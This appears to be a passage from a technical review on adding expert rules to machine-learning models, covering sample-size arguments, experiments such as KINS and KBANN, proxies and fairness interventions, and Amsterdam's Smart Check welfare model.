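Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations. If the model may give either answer to each combination, $H$ contains $2^{1024}$ models. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$), about 7,130 examples are enough. A correct rule that fixes the answer for half of the combinations leaves $2^{512}$ models, and then about 3,580 examples are enough.

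These numbers are guarantees for the worst case. If all combinations are equally common, a learner that memorizes answers will have seen 90% of them after about 2,360 examples. With the rule, it needs to see only 80% of the half that the rule doesn't cover, which takes about 1,650 examples. The rule therefore reduces the number of examples needed by 30% rather than by half.

Restricting the form of the model can reduce the number of training examples needed far more than adding a rule does. Suppose the model must be a single "and" condition, in which each of the ten inputs must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. There are only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such models, and 140 examples are enough if one of these models is correct. If an expert knows how two of the inputs enter the condition, the number falls only to 118. Many interpretable models are already restricted in this way, so adding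 a rule to them reduces the number of examples needed by less.

### The cost of a wrong rule

The argument above assumes that $H$ contains the right model. Enforcing a wrong rule removes that model from $H$, and adding more data cannot restore it. If an enforced rule covers 20% of cases and is wrong on 30% of those, the model is wrong on at least $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of all cases.

Such a rule can still help for a while, but only as long as the model would do worse than the rule on the cases it covers. With few records, a model without the rule might be wrong on 40% of those cases, which adds 8 percentage points to its total error, so the rule lowers total error by 2 points. With many records, the model's own error on those cases might fall to 10%, or 2 points of total error, and the rule would then raise total error by 4 points.

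Rules that a model must obey can impose a high minimum error, as the DNA rules that Towell and Shavlik used for splice junctions show. In *KINS*, Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini (2022) added a third rule, "neither kind of boundary if no boundary rule holds", so that every sequence gets an answer. That rule applies to 2,836 of the 3,190 sequences and is wrong on 1,184 of those. All the rules together are right for 62% of sequences, so a model that had to obey them would be wrong on 38%, even with unlimited data.

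### Varying the data and the rules

Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, varied the amount of training data and the quality of the rules. They inserted rules into the first layer of an ordinary network and trained it to predict income from census records or to classify the splice-junction sequences. They trained on either 70% or 30% of the data and tested on the rest.

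| Rules and training data | Census accuracy | DNA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, 70% | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| Correct rules, 70% | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| Wrong rules, 70% | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| No rules, 30% | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| Correct rules, 30% | 85.07% | 93.04% |

The correct rules raised accuracy by about 0.3 points with the larger training set and about 1.4 with the smaller one, which is consistent with the sample-size argument. Wrong rules lowered it by 1.4 points on the census data and 2.0 on DNA. These are single figures without error bars, and 0.28 points is only about three of the 957 DNA sequences in the smaller test set. The table also has no results for wrong rules with little data, the most worrying combination because the model has the fewest examples to correct the rules from.

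A decision tree, rather than a person, derived the census rules from the training records. These rules add no information to the records, so any gain from them must come from presenting the same information in a more usable form. Even the smaller census training set had more than 14,000 records, so data was not scarce.

Rules that come from research on teaching are closer to real human knowledge. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) added simple rules of this kind to a network that predicts whether a student will answer correctly. The network was more accurate than the same type of network without the rules, and the paper suggests that such rules can make up for small educational datasets.

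### KINS: rules beside a trainable network

KINS, short for Knowledge Injection via Network Structuring, keeps an ordinary network and adds a module for each rule. Each module computes how fully its rule holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses the smallest value for "and", the largest for "or", and $1 - t$ for "not", where $t$ is the value being negated. For example, if two conditions have values of 0.9 and 0.6, "both" has a value of 0.6 and "either" has a value of 0.9. The network then uses the modules' outputs alongside its other signals.

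A designer can lock the weights inside a module or leave them trainable. In the DNA tests, Magnini and his co-authors locked the parts that detect certain three-letter stop signals and left the main classification rules trainable. The links from the modules to the rest of the network always stay trainable because the designers assume a rule may hold only most of the time. Training can therefore reduce a locked rule's influence to zero, as it can with KENN's rule weights.

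In *Knowledge injection of Datalog rules via Neural Network Structuring with KINS* (2023), Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini repeated the DNA test with more training data and added one on breast cancer. Each figure below is an average over 30 repetitions.

| Test | Training records | Plain network | KINS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 2022 | 1,000 | 94.45% | 94.73% |
| DNA, 2023 | 2,871 | 94.85% | 95.00% |
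| Breast cancer, 2023 | 629 | 96.0% | 96.7% |

All three gains are statistically significant but small. On DNA in 2023, the gain amounts to about five sequences in the whole dataset. The significance tests show that random starting weights and random splits of the records probably don't explain the gains. But every repetition reused the same records, so the tests don't show whether the gains would appear on newly collected data. The breast cancer rules also came from a decision tree, and if that tree was trained on any of the validation records, the rules gave the model some information about those records' labels.

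KBANN, which builds the whole network from the rules, was less accurate than the plain network on both datasets in 2023 (93.2% on DNA and 93.5% on breast cancer). Magnini and colleagues suggest that KINS does better because part of its network is free to adapt to the data. This matters most when the rules are poor, as they are for DNA.

### Missing records, noise and wrong labels

Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, tested whether adding rules to a network protects it from bad training data. They compared a plain network with networks given rules through KINS, KBANN or KILL, the penalty method from the poker test. They used census, DNA and breast cancer data, and either deleted up to 95% of the training records, added random noise to the inputs, or changed up to 90% of the labels. They repeated each test 30 times.

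Only five of the 27 comparisons with the plain network showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce one or two. In four of the five, the network with rules did better. With deleted records, KBANN did better on the census and breast cancer data, and KINS did better on breast cancer. With noisy inputs, no method differed significantly from the plain network.

The DNA results for KBANN are harder to explain. Its accuracy dropped quickly with fewer than about 850 training sequences. Rafanelli and her co-authors attribute the drop to the rules, which work well for only one of the three classes. But almost the same rules gave KBANN its largest advantage with few examples in Towell and Shavlik's experiments, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. The added third rule and the newer training methods may also have contributed.

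KBANN kept nearly 70% accuracy on DNA when 90% of the training labels were wrong, while the other networks fell to about 20%. With that much noise, each of the two wrong labels appears on 45% of sequences and the right one on only 10%, so a model that fits the data well learns to avoid the right answer. KBANN's score is not far above the 62% that the rules achieve alone, which suggests that it learned little from the labels.

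This is what an expert would want from a rule that corrects bad records. Rafanelli and colleagues attribute the result to the injected knowledge staying intact, but they measured only accuracy, not whether the rules' weights or answers had changed. KBANN's weights are trainable, and wrong labels should push them away from the rules, so it is unclear why the knowledge would have survived. KBANN showed no such advantage on the other two datasets.

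### Rules that people contribute to a rule set

The final model in *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (Nair, 2023) is a readable set of rules, some from people and some from data. The program searches for the best set by integer programming, a method for choosing among yes/no options, rather than by gradient descent. It adds a penalty for each human rule it leaves out. At the setting Nair used for tic-tac-toe, the penalty is 5% of the number of training records, so with 1,000 records the program drops a human rule only if that lowers the loss by more than 50 units, or roughly 50 errors.

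The tic-tac-toe task is to decide from a finished board whether X has won. Eight rules, one for each winning line, are enough to do this perfectly. With 5% of the data and no human rules, median accuracy was 59%. Adding all eight rules raised accuracy to 100%, and adding two, four or six gave results in between. The human rules clearly caused this gain, but the full set was also a complete solution to the task. With all the data, the model can learn the eight rules without human help.

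A medical test showed much less benefit. The program predicted whether patients would survive for 30 days, using 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis. The human rules predicted survival for patients who received certain combinations of drugs for mild and severe sepsis. Models with this input were slightly more accurate than models without it at one of five limits on rule-set size, and no less accurate at the others. They also resembled the human rules more closely. However, as the asthma example showed, a link between treatment and survival in hospital records can mislead, and Nair warns that nobody has validated the rules clinically.

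People can also improve a rule set by rejecting rules. Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, predicted which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. The data came from 12,172 patients at Leiden University Medical Center, about 7% of whom returned. A search program, again without gradient descent, found five rules. A medical expert rejected two of them, and the program searched for a replacement for each that didn't use the variable the expert had objected to.

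| | Rejected rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed condition | At least two platelet tests on the first day | At least two white-cell tests on the first day |
| Patients covered, share readmitted | 3,922, 1.9% | 3,958, 1.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve, whole model | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| Disputed condition | High white-cell count on the last day | No test for CRP, a marker of inflammation, on the last day |
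| Patients covered, share readmitted | 464, 16.2% | 839, 3.0% |
| Area under the ROC curve, whole model | 0.705 | 0.704 |

Neither change noticeably affected the model's overall performance. But the replacement for the platelet rule was almost the same as the original. It kept the other two conditions and still depends on how often staff tested a patient's blood, so an expert who finds one version clinically irrelevant may well find the other irrelevant too. The second replacement describes a low-risk group instead of a high-risk one, so patients with very high white-cell counts no longer have their own rule.

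Yang deliberately relies mainly on the data to prevent arbitrary edits. The expert can veto a variable but can't supply a better rule, so the pilot shows that two vetoes barely reduced accuracy, not that human knowledge improved it.

### Accuracy after conditions change

Most of these tests used held-out cases from the same source as the training data. If conditions change, a rule may apply to a different share of cases and may be right more or less often.

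Suppose an exception covers 1% of a hospital's past patients, so adding it raises accuracy on held-out records by at most one point. If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and these patients become 20% of the total, the same exception can raise accuracy by up to 20 points. The error from a wrong rule grows in the same way. If the rule with the 6% error floor covered 60% of cases, the floor would rise to 18%.

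Nair points out that test data often lack the conditions that people add rules to handle. For example, if a regulator has just changed the limit on mortgage lending, a model with the new limit looks less accurate on past records than it will be on future ones.

Some experiments described earlier did test changed conditions. The logarithmic curve for concrete helped most at ages beyond those in the training data, and DeepCTRL's price rule helped on new shop items as long as their sales still tended to follow it. In both cases, the rule was about quantities the model received directly.

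A correct rule helps less when it depends on learned concepts. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of supplying concepts to a fixed rule, such as one that adds up digits: training a detector together with the rule, or using a general-purpose model to read the symbols. Adding 3% random noise to the images reduced accuracy much more for the trained detectors. On one adding task, noise too faint to make the images hard to see was enough to drop their accuracy below the general-purpose model's. The addition rule was still correct, but the detectors had apparently fitted quirks of the training images.

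As with reasoning shortcuts, this may not show in the answers on familiar data. In another digit-adding test, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.986 for the sums but only 0.222 for the digits when the model had no prior knowledge. Randomly deleting parts of the knowledge gradually worsened digit recognition. So added knowledge can improve the model's concepts more than its answers.

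### Whether the surviving rules caused the gain

A model with added rules may be more accurate on new data because it follows those rules. But the rules may also have given training a better starting point, or the method may have changed the model's size or structure in a way that helps regardless of their content.

When added knowledge improves accuracy, the gain may come from the method of adding it rather than from the knowledge itself. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on older language models that receive facts about the names in a text, replacing the matching facts with random ones or with numerical noise. On a medical task, the F1 score was 92.5 without added facts, 94.0 with matching facts, 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with noise. Across 12 datasets, matching facts were no better overall than random ones. Fu and colleagues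 suspect that the models treated all the additions as noise, which can make training more robust.

A control with scrambled content would be useful for both language models with added facts and networks with a few rules, though the two differ greatly. The KINS experiments compare a network that has rule modules with one that has none, so they can't show whether modules with scrambled rules would have helped as much. There is some evidence that the rules' content matters. In tests by Garouani and colleagues, a network with wrong rules did worse than one with no rules, and Towell and Shavlik's networks lost their advantage when random weights replaced the ones from the rules.

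The class-by-class results for KINS are less consistent. In 2022, accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the kind of boundary that the rules recognize 38% of the time and fell by 0.2 points for the kind they recognize 4% of the time. One would expect this if the rules' content were responsible. In the 2023 test, however, accuracy rose equally for both kinds, by less than 0.1 points.

Even if the content of the rules helped, the trained KINS network did not follow them closely. The rules are right for 62% of sequences and the network for 95%, so the network must contradict the rules on about a third of sequences. It could reach that accuracy only because training could override the rules, so any benefit came from using them as evidence rather than as fixed answers.

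In the sepsis and readmission models, by contrast, anyone can read which rules remain, but accuracy hardly changed. Of these tests, only tic-tac-toe had both a large gain in accuracy and human rules visible in the final model.

A better experiment would train the same model in four ways: without rules, with scrambled rules, with correct rules only at the start, and with correct rules locked throughout. It would also count how often each trained model follows the correct rules on new cases where they apply. If the model with rules only at the start was as accurate as the locked one but often broke the rules, the gain would come from the starting point. If the locked model was more accurate, particularly on cases the rules cover, preserving the rules would be the more likely cause.

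## Effects on bias

A biased model may treat groups unfairly, for example by scoring women lower than equally qualified men. It may also rely on an accidental cue, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the look of one hospital's x-rays. Accidental cues cause errors on data from other sources, so testing on such data can reveal them. A model can be unfair and still highly accurate, because the decisions recorded in the data may be unfair.

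People try to prevent unfair treatment by removing a feature such as sex from the model or by requiring that a qualification never lower a score. Experts try to stop a model from using a cue by marking the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training then penalizes the model for responding to them. Both kinds of correction can fail because other inputs often carry the same information.

### How retraining brings back a removed effect

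Suppose an outcome depends on feature A with a coefficient of 1. Feature B has no effect of its own, but its correlation with A is 0.8. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear model trained on enough data gives A a coefficient of 1 and B a coefficient of 0. If a person then sets A's coefficient to zero, A's effect disappears completely from the model's predictions.

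Now someone locks A's term at zero and trains the model further. With half the squared error as the loss, the average slope for B's coefficient $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(bB - A)\,B\big] = b - 0.8.$$

The slope is −0.8 at first, so gradient descent raises $b$ until it reaches 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, $b$ is 0.52 after ten steps. Training from scratch without A also brings $b$ to 0.8.

The edit survives, since A's term is still exactly zero, but most of the bias returns. People one unit higher on A are on average 0.8 units higher on B, so the model scores them $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ higher, which is 64% of the original effect.

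In a linear model, the share of A's effect that returns equals the share of A's variance that the remaining features explain. If a third feature also has a correlation of 0.8 with A, and is related to B only through A, the share rises to 78%. Many features weakly correlated with A can therefore restore as much of its effect as one strongly correlated feature.

B may also have a legitimate effect of its own, say with a coefficient of 0.5. Removing A's term from the trained model leaves that coefficient at 0.5, but retraining raises it to 1.3. In a readable model, anyone who compares B's coefficient or curve before and after retraining can see this increase.

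### Leaving out protected features

Features that reveal a protected attribute, such as sex or race, are called proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV and browsing history as examples. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) found that removing gender before training on Adult, a standard dataset of census records with incomes, barely changed accuracy or the disparity between men and women. Removing the most obvious proxies as well may not be enough. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), a classifier could still predict the protected attributes from features only weakly correlated with them.

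*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) compares leaving out a protected feature before training with neutralizing it afterwards. Its method, train-then-mask, trains the model with the protected feature and then sets that feature to the same value for everyone. In the example above, this would leave B's coefficient at its own value. The table shows the paper's results for linear support vector machines, which add up weighted features and so are additive models whose curves are straight lines. Each cell gives the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

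| Dataset, protected feature | All features used | Feature left out of training | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 17.0 (82.5%) | 16.3 (82.4%) | 9.2 (82.3%) |
| German credit, age | 26 (75%) | 23 (73%) | 19 (74%) |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 35 (76.8%) | 22 (76.5%) | 20 (76.6%) |

Leaving out sex on the income data removed almost none of the gap between groups, while leaving out race on COMPAS removed more than a third of it. Train-then-mask reduced the gap more on all three datasets, but part of the improvement may come from the method choosing a new cut-off after masking. On the income data, the share of men with a high-income prediction fell from 24.3% to 18.8%, while the share of women rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%. The remaining gap is expected because the method doesn't try to equalize the groups and keeps whatever differences the other features produce.

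This kind of removal is easy in an additive model. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) trained such a model on COMPAS, then deleted the parts for race, which significantly reduced the disparity for every racial category. The model was not retrained, so its other curves could not change to compensate. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) splits a model into single-feature effects and interactions, so that a person can remove sex from both. However, *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reports a large loss of accuracy on artificial data after removing every term that involved a sensitive feature.

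### Keeping the effect from returning

A team can use train-then-mask each time it retrains, but this requires the protected attribute in the training data, which a company may not be allowed to collect. Deleting an unfair condition from a rule, as UMNAI suggests, doesn't keep the effect from returning.

Another option is to remove the proxy's correlation with the protected feature. The Correlation Remover in Fairlearn, a fairness library, subtracts the part of each feature that a protected feature predicts linearly (*BiMi Sheets*, 2025). In the example, it would replace B with $B - 0.8A$. This new feature is uncorrelated with A, so retraining leaves the new feature's coefficient at zero. However, the calculation needs A for every new case, and it removes only linear relationships. If B varies more widely in one group than in the other, a flexible curve could still identify that group from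 very high and very low values of B. *BiMi Sheets* therefore recommends the method mainly for linear and closely related models. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends this type of correction to more models. On the income data, it brought the estimated effects of sex and race on the predictions close to zero.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) changes the loss instead of the features. Its method removes the protected feature's influence and penalizes changes in the other features' influence, which in the example would keep B's coefficient near its original value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes replacing a proxy with an adjusted version that reveals less about the protected group but still helps prediction. Deleting proxies one at a time is less reliable. In one case from *Use Privacy in Data-Driven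 Systems* (2017), retraining after such a deletion produced a new proxy that combined three other features.

The desired outcome can also be part of the training objective. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) does this for boosted additive models, using demographic parity, which requires that all groups get favourable predictions at the same rate. This targets the total gap between groups, whichever features produce it, but it also discourages differences that come from legitimate features.

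### Penalizing reliance on a feature

For accidental cues, an expert often can't delete the input, because the same pixels may matter in other images. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead let the expert mark irrelevant inputs separately for each training example. If $M_{nd}$ is 1 where input $d$ shouldn't matter for example $n$ and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

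$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalizes the model if a small change in a marked input would change its predictions, and the third keeps the weights small.

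If a two-class model gives the first class a probability of $\hat y = \sigma(wx)$, the slope inside the brackets is $w(1 - 2\hat y)$. With $w = 2$ and $\hat y = 0.9$, the slope is −1.6, so the penalty is $2.56\,\lambda_1$. At $\hat y = 0.5$ the slope is zero for any $w$, so in this case the penalty acts mainly on confident predictions.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching that of a network trained on digits without squares. In another test, they added four measurements of flowers to data on breast tumours. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81%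 when the flower measurements were missing from the test data, but with it, accuracy stayed almost the same.

An expert doesn't have to mark every example. On a set of simple coloured images, marking about 5% of them was enough to make the network switch from one valid rule to another, and 0.2% was enough if every training batch included marked examples. Held-out data may contain the same misleading cue, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size.

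If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, their method can train a series of models, each penalized for using the inputs that earlier ones relied on most. An expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most sense. Later methods such as ProtoPDebug made correction more interactive. The network's switch there from branches to a chain resembles the shift from A to B.

### Better saliency maps without better predictions

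These penalties are based on the assumption that a model will do better on new images if it relies on the right part of an image. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction.

One test combined chest x-rays from two collections. In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one collection, and in the test data 90% came from the other. A second test, on pneumonia, did the same with x-rays taken from the front and from the back. Experts had outlined the relevant areas in the pneumonia x-rays, and a circle excluded the edges of the heart x-rays.

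The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) and the overlap between the saliency map and the relevant area (1 is perfect). GradMask penalizes slopes outside the relevant area, like the method of Ross and colleagues. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside that area and penalizes the network if its internal encoding of the image changes.

| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
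|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Training only on shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart images, the method with the highest AUC didn't improve the overlap. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but predicted no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best AUC and slightly worse overlap than ordinary training. But on artificial images with a separate misleading mark, methods with better overlap also predicted better.

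A likely explanation is that the cue in real x-rays isn't confined to one place. A scanner's contrast affects how the lungs appear as well as the shoulders, so a network can still identify the scanner from the lungs. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters built from the relevant area may also respond to features outside it.

The methods can also hurt performance when there is no misleading cue. When the two collections were balanced, ActDiff lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63. The comparison also favored the penalties in one respect, because they were tuned on validation data with the same reversed cue as the test data, which a hospital would rarely have. But the training sets were small and the reversals extreme, so the results don't rule out a closer link between saliency and accuracy in other settings.

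All of these networks are opaque. In an additive model, a strong enough penalty on one feature across all records flattens its curve, so retraining can shift the effect to correlated features. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) found the same shift in a non-additive model. After retraining with a penalty on the influence of sex, the share of the disparity attributed to sex fell to zero, but the shares attributed to marital status and relationship rose, and the penalty did not remove the total disparity.

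### Monotonicity as a fairness requirement

A person can restrict the direction of a feature's effect instead of hiding the feature. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, propose such monotonicity constraints for two ethical principles: a model shouldn't penalize people for good qualities, and it should favour the less fortunate when everything else is equal.

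They show how easily ordinary models break the first principle. A neural network trained on data from 19,064 law students predicted who would pass the bar exam from their grades and their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. The data included few such students, so the network had probably fitted noise. An additive model without constraints also penalized some students for higher grades. Constraining its curves for grades and LSAT scores to rise prevented this, and test accuracy went from 94.89% to 94.97%.

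On Taiwanese credit card records, the unconstrained additive model predicted fewer defaults for people five or six months behind on their payments than for people two or three months behind. Constraining the payment-delay curve alone had almost no effect on accuracy in a model with two features. With 24 features and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, or about 70 fewer correct predictions on 6,000 test cases. Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to chance because training accuracy barely changed. That explanation isn't fully convincing if both models were tested on the same cases, because a difference this large would be likely by chance only if the models disagreed on very many of them.

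The test of the second principle used 619,327 requests from teachers for classroom funding. The constraints required that a project never rank lower because its school is poorer or because it reaches more students. In the model with 28 features, a richer group of schools got favourable predictions more often than a poorer one by at most 0.75 percentage points without the constraints and 0.26 with them. The AUC stayed at 0.746. Because the gap was small to begin with, this test provides little evidence about larger disparities.

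As with doses and monitoring visits, a group that the constraint favours can still score lower on average. Suppose a college gives applicants a score of 0.8 if they have many extracurricular activities and 0.2 if they have few, plus 0.1 if they come from a poorer school. If 80% of richer students and 40% of poorer ones have many activities, richer students average 0.68 and poorer students 0.54, even though a poorer student scores 0.1 higher than a richer one with the same level of activities.

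Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this difference. If $f \ge 0$ never gives a poorer student less than an otherwise identical richer one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{richer}] \le C\;\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{poorer}],$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares at any combination of the other inputs. Here $C = 0.8/0.4 = 2$, so the richer average can be at most twice the poorer one. The limit becomes weaker as the groups differ more. The reverse doesn't hold at all, since a model with equal averages can still treat individuals in the wrong order by any amount.

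Monotonicity constraints also affect only the features they are applied to. If past employers marked down older applicants, a constraint can stop the model from lowering a score as experience increases, but retraining could still put the same penalty on the year an applicant left school. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that proxies remain a problem and that the method doesn't suit inputs with no natural order, such as addresses or photographs.

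### Whose rules the model gets

Rules that people add to a model can introduce bias as well as remove it. An investigator who believes that people who move often are more likely to cheat could write that belief into the model as a rule. If the rule is locked, retraining on fairer records can't correct it.

Amsterdam's experience shows how much depends on the people who set the requirements. The city built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, a team of fraud investigators and data scientists spent years on it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the system, says it was a boosted additive model with 15 features, none of them a protected attribute. The city trained it on past investigations and admitted that their labels were open to interpretation. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch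 applicants under the first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalize the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations, a value judgement that more data could not have settled.

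When groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't close every gap between them. Lighthouse Reports claims that reducing one kind of gap always widens another, which is too strong, since a perfect model would wrongly flag nobody in either group. But with an imperfect model, people who define fairness differently can't all get what they want. Averaging their rules may satisfy none of them, and the result of a vote depends on who may take part.

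People affected by a model often have no say in its design. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarizes research in which people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when paid to judge recipients' views accurately. A team therefore can't rely on guessing what recipients would consider fair, and the researchers recommend involving recipients in the design. The data scientists who disagreed about applicants with little debt in the GAM Changer study had a similar limitation, since none of them represented the applicants.

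Amsterdam added its fairness requirement by reweighting the training records rather than constraining the model's form. For example, it gave less weight to investigations that had found a problem if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. In tests on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, although full-time parents fared worse relative to others. In the live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city ended the project that November. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the project as a failed attempt to break with a decade of discriminatory algorithms.

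The cause of the reversal is unclear. Applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier data, which would matter because reweighting balances only the records it is applied to.

### What audits can detect

An auditor can see direct effects by reading a model's curves, such as a penalty for being a woman or a credit score that falls when someone pays early. But the auditor can't tell from the curves alone that a harmless-looking curve has taken on the effect of a removed one. In the example with A and B, the auditor would see a flat line for A and a rising line for B, and would need data on both features to notice the problem.

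The curves may depend on the training method. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate additive models can have different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features could also miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. A curve that looks fair in one model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will be fair, even if both models are equally accurate.

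Comparing outcomes between groups detects effects that pass through proxies, but it requires knowing each person's protected attributes and having enough cases. An audit needs about 640 people in each group for the gap between 13.70% and 17.68% in Amsterdam to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. A narrow exception that covers 20 people can't be tested this way, so someone has to judge the rule itself.

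Privacy law also prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the old process, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

Errors in the labels also distort outcome audits. Suppose 100 applicants from one group have done nothing wrong, but caseworkers label ten of them as cheats. If the model flags those ten and ten others, its true rate of wrongful flags is 20%. The audit counts the first ten flags as correct and reports ten errors among 90 people, or 11%. If someone added a rule to protect the ten mislabeled applicants, the model would be fairer, but the audit would record ten missed cheats.
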